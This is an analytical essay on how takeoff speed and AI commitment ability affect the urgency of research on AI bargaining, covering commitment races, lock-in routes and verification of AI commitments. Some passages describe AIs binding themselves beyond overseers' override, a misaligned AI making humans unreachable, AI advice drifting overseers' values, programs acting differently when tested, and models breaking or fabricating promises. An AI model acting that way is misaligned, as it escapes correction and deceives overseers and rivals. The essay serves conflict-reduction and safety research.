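# How takeoff speed and the timing of AI commitment ability affect the urgency of work on AI bargaining

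## The argument for early work on AI bargaining and the timing claim inside it

Research on AI bargaining is about what powerful AI systems will do when their interests conflict, including how they will divide resources, which threats they will make or give in to, and when they will fight. A small group of researchers, many connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk (which tries to reduce the risk of vast suffering from advanced AI), fears that the first such systems could get permanently stuck in a bad way of bargaining. These researchers therefore favour starting now on conflict-reduction work, meaning research or policy aimed specifically at preventing destructive conflict between such systems.

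The urgency of this work depends mostly on whether AI systems gain the ability to make irrevocable commitments before good advice about which ones to make is available. If they gain it while their own judgment is still poor and nobody can overrule them, an early mistake could last. But if good advice comes first, later researchers, human or AI, could probably do the same work better and with less effort, and someone choosing between problems today could reasonably leave this one to them.

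The programme goes back to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF Research agenda* of December 2019, which drew on fields including game theory, international relations and machine learning to look for ways to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). The foundation's research group took the name Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the group published a new agenda in April 2026 on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

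### Chicken and incompatible commitments

A bargaining policy is the rule by which an agent decides what to demand, accept, threaten and punish when interests conflict. A commitment is a step that binds the agent's later behaviour, and changing one's own values or decision rule counts as one. The game of Chicken shows why an agent might want to make a commitment at all. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. With illustrative numbers, A's payoff first:

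| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A tears out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see. A can now only go straight. Swerving gives B −1 and crashing gives B −10, so B swerves, and A wins because it gave up the option to swerve. This works only if B sees A throw out the wheel in time and A really cannot steer, even with a spare wheel. Commitment ability here means the ability to make a commitment that others can verify and that neither the agent nor its overseers can undo.

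Now suppose both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Doing so would have won against a driver who could still swerve, but here each driver gets −10. Their commitments are incompatible, meaning that the parties cannot all get what they have bound themselves to insist on, so carrying out the commitments leads to conflict.

This can happen even when both drivers choose sensibly. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B throws out the wheel before seeing what A has done, and assume that both swerve if neither is bound. Binding then gives A an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, and holding back gives −*p*, so binding is better whenever *p* is below one in ten. If each driver puts the chance at 5 percent, both bind and are certain to crash, although each made the best choice given their beliefs. A worse crash makes drivers more careful (at −1,000 the threshold falls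 to one in a thousand), but a sufficiently confident driver still binds.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton treats incompatible commitments as a central way rational agents could blunder into catastrophe. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. If an AGI is unsure what its counterparts have committed to, its best choice may be to accept only a narrow range of settlements and punish anyone who refuses them. Its counterpart may do the same with a different range.

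### Why agents would commit early, and in ignorance

In Chicken, both drivers decide at the same time, but in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked what happens when agents can choose when to decide. He used "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. Such an agent picks the least bad option even if someone's past bullying is the reason all its options are bad. It threatens others when it expects them to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, unless doing so would invite enough further threats to outweigh the gain. Kokotajlo therefore calls consequentialists bullies and cowards. When several of them interact, whoever commits first sets the incentives, and the rest adjust to them.

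Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the others when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that has worked out what its rival is committed to, perhaps by simulating it, will adapt to that knowledge, and so it has already come second. Learning about other agents is therefore a disadvantage in itself. One drastic way to avoid this is to become "updateless", which means following from now on whatever policy looks best on present beliefs, regardless of what one learns later. Kokotajlo compares that step to making many commitments at once.

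The ignorance follows from the hurry. Each agent does have a reason to wait, because more thought should produce a better commitment. But waiting also leaves time for a rival to go first. All of them would gain if all of them thought longer, and each gains by moving a little before the others, so they commit sooner and know less when they do it than would be good for any of them. Kokotajlo likens this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass on a growing pot or to grab the larger share and end the game. (On the standard analysis the first player grabs at once.)

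In his example of how this could end badly, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist, and heavily punish, anyone who bullies them. But one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable standards of fairness. The Nash solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of resources, war leaves both with nothing, A can use everything it gets, and B can use at most half a unit. The Nash product is largest at an even split. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky,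 A should get twice as much as B, or ⅔ against ⅓, because A could gain at most 1 and B at most ½. If A holds to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, A insists on ⅔ and B on ½, which is more than there is to divide, and each sees the other's demand as unfair. If they swap standards, the demands total only ⅚ and there is no war. So a difference in standards leads to war only if the standards also favour their holders. This limits the cases the example covers, although agents that choose their standards for advantage would tend to meet the condition.

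One objection is that humans face similar incentives, yet brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code, that others would find the commitment easier to believe, and that retaliation and reputation may restrain an AGI less than they restrain people. He adds that humans do behave this way to some extent, especially under anarchy. The points about code and credibility matter most, and both concern what AI systems will be able to do. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't bind herself to it. According to the race argument, agents have a motive to commit early, and this becomes dangerous when an agent with a toddler's judgement can also bind itself to its commitments.

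There may also be better policies than the ones in Kokotajlo's story. Clifton mentions a rule from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, for bargainers whose standards of fairness differ. Suppose two agents are splitting $10, and the first demands $6 while the second thinks $5 each is fair. Under the rule, the second accepts with a probability slightly below five in six, so the first expects slightly less than the $5 it would have got from an even split. This deters anyone who knows or guesses the rule before settling on a demand, but not someone who had already fixed a demand based on a wrong guess. In that case the second agent still refuses a little more than one time in six, which is a terrible rate if refusal means war.

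*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), offers a more sweeping version of the same hope. It proposed a way to stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Its author soon became less sure and put the chance of success at 75 percent, because both parties must think clearly and finalise a commitment before they picture each other accurately enough to be open to threats. Even if the method works for superintelligences, it may come too late for less capable systems that make commitments before superintelligence exists. Nobody has observed a commitment race between AGIs, and Kokotajlo described his own claims as weakly held.

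### The lock-in argument

Lock-in is a state in which a policy persists because nobody is able, or has reason, to change it. Combined with the race argument, it gives the case for starting now. Here it is premise by premise, with a note on which premises concern time:

1. Several powerful AI agents, or powers equipped with AI, will bargain with one another over high stakes. *(Partly about time, because they may coexist early or only later.)*
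2. Some of their first bargaining policies may be bad enough to cause catastrophic conflict. *(About the quality of the policies.)*
3. Those policies may become permanent before anyone corrects them. *(About time.)*
4. Work done now can improve the policies. *(Mostly about whether the research is any good, though its results must also reach developers soon enough.)*
5. Later work cannot replace it. *(About time.)*

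Someone may accept that bargaining could go catastrophically wrong and that research could help, but deny that bargaining policies will become fixed before the research can influence them. That person has a reason to want the research done at some point, but no particular reason to want it done this year.

Early policies may be bad even if the machines are neither badly built nor malicious. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to total nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. Torges thinks more intelligence would not necessarily have saved them, because many settlements can be better for both sides than fighting, but each side prefers a different one and, however skilled they are, they can't identify one as the right one.

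Separate development makes a mismatch more likely. An AI system usually does well against counterparts like those it trained with, and a rival company's system may be different. Torges offers a human parallel from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. Henrich and colleagues (2005) found that average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies, while Western university students usually averaged 42 to 48 percent. Most studies of games between people from different cultures also find less cooperation than within a single culture. Torges treats this finding as weak evidence, since distrust of strangers could also produce it. At best, the human parallel suggests that training might give AI systems different standards, as upbringing can for people.

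Wiser successors might not be able to fix a mismatch between their standards. Development may already have locked those standards in, and repairing the mismatch is itself a bargaining problem. Any common standard favours one successor over the other, so they have to bargain over which to adopt, and that bargaining could fail in the same way. Torges allows that sufficiently reasonable agents might escape this regress by reasoning together about what a fair standard would be, but sees no guarantee that training will select for such agents.

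He also thinks it helps that present-day developers, unlike their successors, don't know which arrangement would favour them. This gives them less to haggle over, so they can concentrate on avoiding war. His view is in some tension with Kokotajlo's argument, in which ignorance causes the trouble. I think the two are compatible, because the effect of ignorance depends on what the ignorant party does.

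 Ignorance is dangerous in an agent that binds itself alone, and useful to parties who are trying to reach an agreement.

### When work on conflict in particular makes a difference

Suppose the lock-in argument holds. Work on conflict could still be redundant, if the ordinary business of making AI capable and aligned prevents conflict anyway. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni took up this question in 2022 in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of three posts for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They consider only technical work, such as tools that let AI systems inspect one another, or training environments that don't reward spite. The conflict they have in mind is "unendorsed", meaning that it results from decisions that none of the AIs' human principals would endorse after proper reflection. (An AI that starts a war because its owner wants one is a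 different problem.)

For such work to matter, at least one of these two conditions must hold:

- *Conflict isn't costly.* No outcome exists that all the AGIs in the dispute would prefer to fighting, for instance because one of them is purely spiteful.
- *Capabilities aren't sufficient.* AGIs that are able to start a conflict costly to themselves may still be unable to avoid it.

At least one of these must hold as well:

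- *Intent alignment isn't sufficient.* An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its overseers want, though it may misjudge what that is. Such AIs, with the abilities they would probably have, could still end up in unendorsed conflict.
- *Intent alignment isn't necessary.* Even where alignment fails, developers can still make an AI less prone to conflict.

None of the four claims includes a date, but the reasons they might be true involve timing. The claim about capabilities is an example. Clifton expects that very capable AGIs could often prove their strength to each other instead of fighting to find out who is stronger, and could bind themselves to a peace that both sides want. Neither ability removes the problem of incompatible commitments, and a greater power to commit could make it worse. The problems that these abilities would solve may also persist for a while. Early in takeoff, an AGI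 that stops to design a more transparent successor may fall behind a competitor, and AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or foresee their disputes.

The case that alignment isn't sufficient depends even more on timing. The scenarios that Center on Long-Term Risk researchers list include AIs that lock in designs unable to solve commitment problems, and catastrophes that leave overseers unable to correct an AI's misunderstanding of what they want. The researchers tentatively favour two research directions. One is work to keep intent-aligned AIs from locking in catastrophic bargaining decisions. The other is the study of where conflict-prone preferences such as spite come from, which depends much less on a race to commit and might help even if AI becomes misaligned at an early stage. They say their conditions show only what is possible, and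 they expect the real disagreements to be about how likely and how large the conflicts are, and how much a given piece of work reduces them.

The speed of takeoff and the timing of multipolarity affect those quantities most directly. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a gradual one lasts years. Multipolarity is early if several AI systems or AI-equipped powers of comparable strength exist during takeoff, and late if one system or power leads through takeoff and meets comparable rivals only afterwards.

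Torges connects these features to the drivers' problem with a simple model of two AI developers. In a close race, each developer fixes its choices before seeing the other's, like two drivers throwing out their steering wheels at the same time. If one developer is clearly ahead, the follower can observe the leader's choice and adapt to it. Coordination is nearly guaranteed in the model only in this second case. But a developer that far ahead may also have a decisive advantage, which would leave it little need to bargain with the follower.

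## Whether early bargaining policies matter only if commitments are irrevocable

The third premise of the lock-in argument is that early bargaining policies may become permanent before anyone corrects them. On a strong reading, early policies matter *only if* the first powerful AI systems can bind themselves irrevocably before anyone can intervene.

The strong reading makes irrevocable commitment necessary for lasting harm, but such commitment clearly isn't sufficient. An AI might bind itself to something helpful, such as cooperating with anyone who has made the same commitment. Even aggressive commitments don't always lead to conflict, including when attempts to commit never fail. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models two negotiators who can each make a binding commitment at a small cost. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes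 survive the repeated elimination of strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. In two of them one negotiator takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict.

### The case for the claim

If people can still change a bargaining policy, they will change it once they see that it is bad. Conflict harms both the AI that fights and its overseers, so both have a motive to look for flaws in the policy. Small disputes or simulations may expose these flaws before a large dispute does. An AI that can improve itself would presumably try to improve its bargaining rule too.

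An example from Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Clifton's co-authors, shows why it helps to be able to revoke a commitment. Alice is so afraid of a fight that she decides to accept any offer above 20 percent, unaware of Yudkowsky's rule for discouraging unfair offers. She can switch to that rule when she learns of it, unless she has bound herself to her original policy. In that case she will keep accepting bad offers that she now knows how to discourage.

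Aggressive policies are also less tempting when they can be revoked, because they make weak threats, like the toddler's in Kokotajlo's example. In some bargaining models, commitments wear off at random times. The parties still begin with incompatible demands, but this only delays agreement until one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms.

This is a good argument, but it assumes that someone notices the flaw in time, sees it as a flaw, and still has the means to fix it. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the policy can still be changed.

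### Wars that start before anyone changes the policy

A bargaining policy can cause permanent harm even if it can be revoked. Suppose two AI systems have standing instructions to demand 60 percent of any disputed resource and to fight if the other side refuses. Their overseers can edit these instructions at any time. A dispute arises, both systems follow their instructions, and the resulting war kills millions of people. The overseers can change the instructions the next day, but that won't undo the deaths.

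Two systems that are free to back down may still go to war, even if both see it coming. In Chicken, a driver who can still steer would rather swerve than crash, but if both drivers can steer, each may hold on a little longer in the hope that the other gives way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements describes another reason to keep a revocable commitment. Suppose A demands 60 percent but will back down if B has committed to an incompatible demand. If B knows this, B can commit to 90 percent and leave A with 10. If A would never back down, B does best to accept the remaining 40. So even if A's policy is formally revocable, A has a strategic reason never to revoke it, or to remove the option of doing so.

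Being able to revoke a bad policy gives more protection the faster the policy is corrected relative to how often dangerous disputes arise. Suppose disputes that would turn into catastrophic wars under the policy arise at random at a constant rate of *h* per year, and someone finds and replaces the policy at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that war comes before the policy is replaced is then *h*/(*h* + *r*). With one such dispute a decade and an average of a year to correct the policy, that chance is one in eleven. If correction takes a month on average, it falls to about one in 120. With ten such disputes a year and an average of a year to correct the policy, it is ten in eleven. If the policy is irrevocable, *r* is zero, and war eventually comes if such disputes keep arising.

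The numbers are made up, but they show why being revocable doesn't make a policy safe. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts in a note to its agenda that, even if nothing rules out safe Pareto improvements, AI systems might adopt them too late, after a conflict has broken out. It gives this risk less emphasis because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to use it early.

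### Designs that rule out later agreements

Developers can also close off a good way of avoiding conflict without making any decision about bargaining. The agenda calls it "implementation lock-out" when early systems leave their successors unable to carry out a safe Pareto improvement. Its main example involves a surrogate goal, something harmless that an agent is made to care about so that threats are aimed at it instead of at what really matters. If an AI gives in to threats against its surrogate goal about as readily as it would to threats against people, a threatener loses nothing by aiming at the surrogate goal, and nobody gets hurt if the threat is carried out.

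Developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals might forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to guard against misalignment. This rule is revocable, since humans can approve a change at any time. But if a war between AIs wipes out humanity, the rule accidentally becomes permanent because nobody is left to approve a change. The surviving AI then can't adopt a surrogate goal, however much it might reduce the harm in later conflicts with other AIs.

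The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception that would let an AI change its values by adopting a surrogate goal when it cannot check in with humans. It thinks this would add minimal misalignment risk. That may be a bit optimistic, because the exception gives a misaligned AI a reason to make humans unreachable, and someone has to define in advance what counts as a surrogate goal. Still, if the definition is tight, the AI gains very little, and writing the exception takes almost no effort.

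Lacking an ability can damage an AI's bargaining in the same way as following a bad rule. If an AI can't prove its intentions to a rival, or check the rival's, the two may fail to reach a deal that both would like. As long as someone can rebuild the AI, this matters only if a serious dispute comes first. But the AI's developers may be too worried about falling behind to stop and rebuild it, or a war may remove them. Either could happen even if the AI has made no commitments.

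### When asking the overseers does not help

An AI's overseers are the natural people to correct it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the sequence by Clifton and co-authors, considers the objection that an intent-aligned AI would simply ask them what they want. Such an AI should check its understanding of their wishes whenever it can, especially before an irreversible step like starting a destructive conflict. Consultation might still fail to prevent a catastrophe in six ways, which depend on irrevocability to different degrees.

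1. **The AI binds itself before asking.** This needs an irrevocable commitment. It might involve no outward action that would prompt the AI to ask, because an AI could bind itself by resolving to follow an updateless rule from now on. The 2022 post suggests that overseers might instruct their AIs to avoid some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.
2. **There is no time to ask.** Delay is enough here. Two AI systems might begin and finish an exchange of attacks before a human has read the question.
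3. **The overseers are dead or out of reach.** This needs neither an irrevocable commitment nor a slow reply, since no reply is coming. The value-change rule is an example.
4. **The AI doesn't realise it has misunderstood them.** Delay is enough, if the mistake stays hidden until the conflict starts. Clifton and co-authors distinguish preferences about outcomes, such as how bad a particular war would be, from preferences about how to think through a difficult bargaining problem. An AI might know perfectly well that its overseers hate war and still be wrong about how they would want it to weigh a small risk of war against a better deal.
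5. **The overseers give good advice that the AI can't follow.** They may tell it to seek a verified truce when it has no means of verifying one. Delay in rebuilding the AI is enough, and the problem lasts if nobody is able to rebuild it.
6. **The overseers' own values have shifted.** This needs neither irrevocable commitment nor delay. The AI asks in good time and the overseers approve a decision that they would once have rejected.

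The last case is particularly hard to spot because, from the outside, the consultation seems to have worked. For example, a government might take advice from an AI about its rivals for years. Even without trying to manipulate anyone, the AI might keep presenting disputes in terms of relative power until its overseers are comfortable with a threat that would have horrified them at the start.

Clifton and co-authors count the resulting war as unendorsed. Their test is whether the human principal, at the time the AI was deployed, would have endorsed the conflict on reflection, so approval on the day of the decision doesn't settle the matter. The test allows for values that improve after deployment, as long as the earlier person would have reached the same improvement through careful thought. In practice, overseers may have no way of knowing whether a change in their values meets that condition,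 because nobody can go back and ask the earlier person.

### Policies that nobody sees a reason to change

A policy might also last when there is time and means to correct it, because the people or AIs in charge of it are content with it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats such cases as central to lock-in. In them, the people with power could change their views and then change society, but they don't.

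The essay responds to the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long periods. History seems to support the objection, since empires and moral codes keep changing. Forethought answers that much of this change had causes that advanced AI could remove. Rulers died, they couldn't choose the next generation's values, and new technology upset their plans. Digital minds don't age, their makers may be able to choose their values precisely, and technological surprises become rarer as fewer discoveries remain. Forethought therefore sees no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence, in which early events have a large and lasting effect on later ones without fully determining them.

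A revocable policy can last indefinitely if the risk of its being replaced falls fast enough. Suppose each AI passes its bargaining policy to a successor, with a 10 percent chance at each handover that someone replaces the policy. It then has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten handovers and about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving fifty. But if each generation halves the risk for the next, perhaps by picking successors that are more attached to the policy, the chance of survival never falls below about 81 percent, however many handovers follow. Forethought calls the general pattern "lock-in escape velocity". In its example, a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty, without ever needing a step that is irrevocable in itself.

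In 2025, DiGiovanni used the idea of "wisdom concepts" to offer a possible explanation for why a succession of increasingly capable AIs would stay attached to a bad policy. These concepts help define what it means for a decision to be a catastrophic mistake, but no clearly objective test can show that one view of them is more correct than another. They include how to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence, how to allow for possibilities one hasn't thought of, which decision theory to follow, and what counts as good philosophy.

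An AI might become excellent at every task with a checkable answer and still have attitudes to these concepts that we would reject on reflection. It would also use those attitudes to judge any proposed improvement to them. DiGiovanni illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between two copies of an extremely capable, aligned AI about how to deal with superintelligences in other universes. They readily agree to do whatever is best by the most reasonable standards, then try to say which standards are reasonable. Asking more copies of themselves doesn't help. Looking up what their developers thought helps little, because they would have to "idealize" those thoughts and don't know what that means.

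The problem with wisdom concepts differs from Alice's because the standards themselves are in dispute. When Alice hears of Yudkowsky's rule, she can tell by her existing standards that it would have served her better.

Decision theory provides a more concrete case. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses by what its actions physically cause. If it realises that this loses it money in some situations, it may rewrite itself, but it will judge the rewrite by what the rewrite causes. It would arrange to cooperate with future copies of itself, because the rewrite affects how they behave. It would see no benefit in changing how it deals with an agent that predicted its behaviour long ago, because nothing it does now can change that prediction. An agent that started out caring about such predictions would rewrite itself differently, so the two agents can end up with different bargaining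 policies even though both are free to change throughout. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the same point about its own proposals. It says attitudes to decision theory aren't self-correcting, so how willing later AIs are to use safe Pareto improvements might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans, even if nobody has locked those attitudes in.

Clifton and DiGiovanni argued in 2024 that seeing which rule "wins" offers very little guidance, whatever "winning" means. If it means avoiding plans that are certain to do worse than some alternative, agents with very different beliefs can all meet that standard. If it means doing well in the long run, the usual proofs assume that an agent can keep trying, which is impossible after a lock-in event. A good track record is evidence only if similar causes will operate in future, which the record alone can't establish. And if a rule wins because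 its recommendations feel right, we are no longer judging it by its consequences.

The argument about retries seems especially strong for bargaining, because nobody can run many major wars between AIs to find out which policy works best. Developers can run simulations, but then they have to decide how much they can infer about a real war from a simulated one, which raises the question about similar causes again.

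If there is no objective test, as DiGiovanni argues, then today's researchers don't have one either, and it is not obvious why we should trust them more than their successors. But DiGiovanni's standard is what we would endorse on reflection, and the case for early thought doesn't require us to be unusually wise, because competition might push the people closest to AI development towards views that spread for reasons other than merit. Thinking in advance, or setting norms about whom to defer to, might protect them. That seems reasonable to me, but it supports careful philosophy in general more than research on bargaining. It is also unclear how far capable reasoners would diverge. They might agree on everything that matters for avoiding wars, even if they never agree about the foundations.

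### How much these routes add

A defender of the original claim could accept that these routes exist but reply that they are less certain than irrevocable commitment and easier to correct. The proponents' own statements give this reply some support. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, and says only that this is arguably "not overwhelmingly likely". It wants to give developers and AIs a checklist of simple mistakes that lead to lock-out. But it acknowledges that most of the risk may come from broad commitment races, which a checklist would do little about, or from mistakes that people and AIs would avoid if they just knew about safe Pareto improvements.

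The reply is most convincing for bad designs. A developer who hears about the problem with the value-change rule can add an exception in an afternoon, and good documents in an AI's training data might prevent many similar mistakes.

The argument that a bad policy can be corrected later is less convincing for wars, because even an easy correction would come too late if the war had already happened. This route is uncertain mainly because a serious dispute has to arise while the bad policy is in force, which depends on how long the policy lasts and how often disputes occur. Of the routes that don't need irrevocable commitment, I'd give this one the most weight, because it requires only a bad policy, a slow correction and a serious dispute in the meantime.

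The routes through shifted values and unchecked attitudes are the most speculative. Nothing stops the overseers or the AIs from reconsidering, but they may never see a reason to. The evidence that this would happen is almost entirely philosophical argument, and I find it hard to say whether the resulting policies would be catastrophic or just different from ours.

Irrevocable commitment remains the clearest reason for hurry, because it defeats even a successor who sees the mistake and badly wants to fix it. But it isn't necessary. A more accurate condition is that an early bargaining policy can do lasting harm if the harm occurs, or the chance of correction disappears, before anyone corrects the policy. What has to come first differs by route:

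| Route | Lasting harm becomes possible if... | Irrevocable commitment needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | an AI gains commitment ability and uses it badly before good advice reaches it | Yes |
| War under a revocable policy | a catastrophic dispute breaks out before someone notices and replaces the policy | No |
| Unsuitable design | those able to change the design die, lose control or run out of time before they repair it | No |
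| Shifted overseers | overseers come to depend on AI advice before they have a way to notice that it is distorting their values | No |
| Unchecked attitudes | AIs take over reflection on foundational questions before they have starting attitudes that people would endorse on reflection | No |

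## When AI systems will be able to make binding commitments

AI systems can cause lasting harm through binding commitments only once they are able to make them. This ability has three parts, which may develop years apart. An AI must be able to bind itself, its rivals must believe that it is bound, and its overseers must be unable to override the commitment. The same conditions apply to a driver who tries to win at Chicken by throwing out the steering wheel. The driver must really be unable to steer, the other driver must see this, and nobody else in the car can have a way to steer it, as a driving instructor with a second set of controls would.

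An irrevocable commitment can lead to disaster even if no one believes it. If an AI irrevocably commits to fight if its demand is refused, it will do so whether or not its rival believed the commitment. Being believed makes the commitment profitable, so it mostly affects how often an AI would want to make one. An AI that wrongly expects to be believed is especially dangerous, because it takes on all the risk and gets none of the benefit.

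### Binding oneself

An AI could bind itself by modifying itself, for instance by retraining its neural network until it has no inclination to back down. It could also build a successor with the policy it wants and hand over control to it. Or it could deploy a subagent, a separate program that follows fixed instructions and controls whatever is at stake.

Deploying a subagent takes much less skill than retraining a network or designing a successor. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, already hold money and pay it out only under set conditions. Their makers can write them so that nobody can change them afterwards. But a smart contract binds its owner only through the money it holds, and can't stop anyone from starting a war.

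Self-modification is harder for today's deployed systems, partly because developers control the weights (the numbers that determine how a network behaves) and don't normally let a model rewrite its own. An AI would also need to know that the change had worked, and nobody can yet tell from a large network's weights what it will do in every dispute.

Without such a mechanism, a language model's announcement of what it will do is a poor commitment device. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six simple games. They assigned each model a public announcement of what it would do, showed it the other players' announcements, and let it choose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements in about 57 percent of scenarios. This is weak evidence about how models treat their own promises, since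 they hadn't chosen the announcements and faced no penalty for ignoring them.

A promise can also be empty because the AI has no means of keeping it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests for things like a reminder the next morning. Four small open models, with no tools and no information about their own situation, promised something they couldn't do or claimed to have done it in 46 percent of replies. A frontier model did so in 4 percent. An AI that stops running when the conversation ends can't bind itself to retaliate next month, however capable it is. It would need a way to run later and control over the means of retaliation, and at present it depends on its deployer for both.

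Some experiments supply the missing enforcement from outside. In *CoopEval* (2026), language models propose contracts for sharing the gains from cooperation and vote on which one to adopt. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that models bargain poorly when their positions are asymmetric, and tested whether negotiating their own contracts would help. Such contracts need an authority that knows the terms and can step in when someone breaks them. Rival governments have no such authority over them, and neither would AIs more powerful than any court.

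### Being believed

A rival can check a commitment most directly by reading the program that will carry it out. Open-source game theory studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

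Cooperation can be stable when programs can read each other's code. For example, a program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself, so that anyone who submits a different program meets defection. But it would also defect against a friendly program written slightly differently. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies a more flexible program called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, because a theorem of logic (Löb's theorem) implies that both will find the proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

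Language models are already fairly good at reading short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when comments and revealing class names were removed, and 84 percent when every name was scrambled. An error rate of one in eight would be far too high if a mistake meant war, but o4-mini is now an old model. Newer language models wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' library of computer-checked proofs about how small programs behave against one another, which runs to about 159,000 lines.

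An advanced AI's bargaining policy is likely to be spread across a huge neural network. Proving anything about such a network is much harder than reading a short program, so this is probably the bigger obstacle. An AI could get around it by handing the decision to a short subagent. Its rival would then have to understand only the subagent, as long as the subagent really controlled the decision.

Most of the theory assumes that last condition holds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, for example, assume that each player sees the other's real program. Duclaux and colleagues considered the case where both players can swap their program for another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action they like. They proved that the stable outcomes in pure strategies (without randomising) are then exactly those of the ordinary game in which nobody reads any code, so both players defect in the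 Prisoner's Dilemma.

### How a rival knows it was shown the true copy

Suppose A sends B a program and says that this program controls A's weapons. B has to establish several things before relying on it:

1. The program that B has read is the one running on A's machines.
2. No other system can use the weapons. A might keep a second AI offline and switch it on when a dispute starts.
3. The program will still be in charge when the dispute comes.
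4. It will behave in a real dispute as it did when B tested it. If a copy can tell that it is in a simulation, it can act peacefully there and aggressively elsewhere.

Testing alone can't settle the fourth point. As Duclaux and colleagues observe, a player can change how its program behaves on any input outside the test set without being caught. Testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish tests from real use.

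Hardware attestation helps with the first point. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on current chips. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can then check the signature and whether the measurement matches the software it expected. The check covers the main processor and the GPU, the chip that runs the AI.

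This technology is already on sale, but it protects best against attackers without physical access to the machine. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), an attack called TEE.fail can extract the signing keys by tapping the memory connection with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker who has the keys can forge reports. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that an ordinary report doesn't show whether the machine is out of an attacker's reach, and it proposes a second signature from the cloud company that houses the machine. *Attestable Audit* also recommends a host with no reason to cheat.

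Attestation may be good enough for two companies that rent servers from a third. Verification between rival governments needs more, because each has physical access to its own data centres and may distrust the other's chip suppliers.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for it in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They divide the task into checking that AI chips are used as their owner declares and checking that there are no undeclared uses, which roughly match the first two points on B's list. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could get around the layers that rely on chips,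 taps and sensors until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

Some of that research is under way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an NVIDIA H200 chip to check what the chip is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed checks through secure hardware still require the inspector to see the customer's code or data. A government might reasonably refuse to show those to an enemy, since they could reveal how to attack the system.

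Bargaining commitments may be harder to verify than the agreements Baker and colleagues consider. Their plan covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas a subagent with a fixed demand could run on one ordinary computer. Verification that relies on people may also fail, because employees who could report a secret data centre may not know that an AI has resolved never to accept less than 60 percent.

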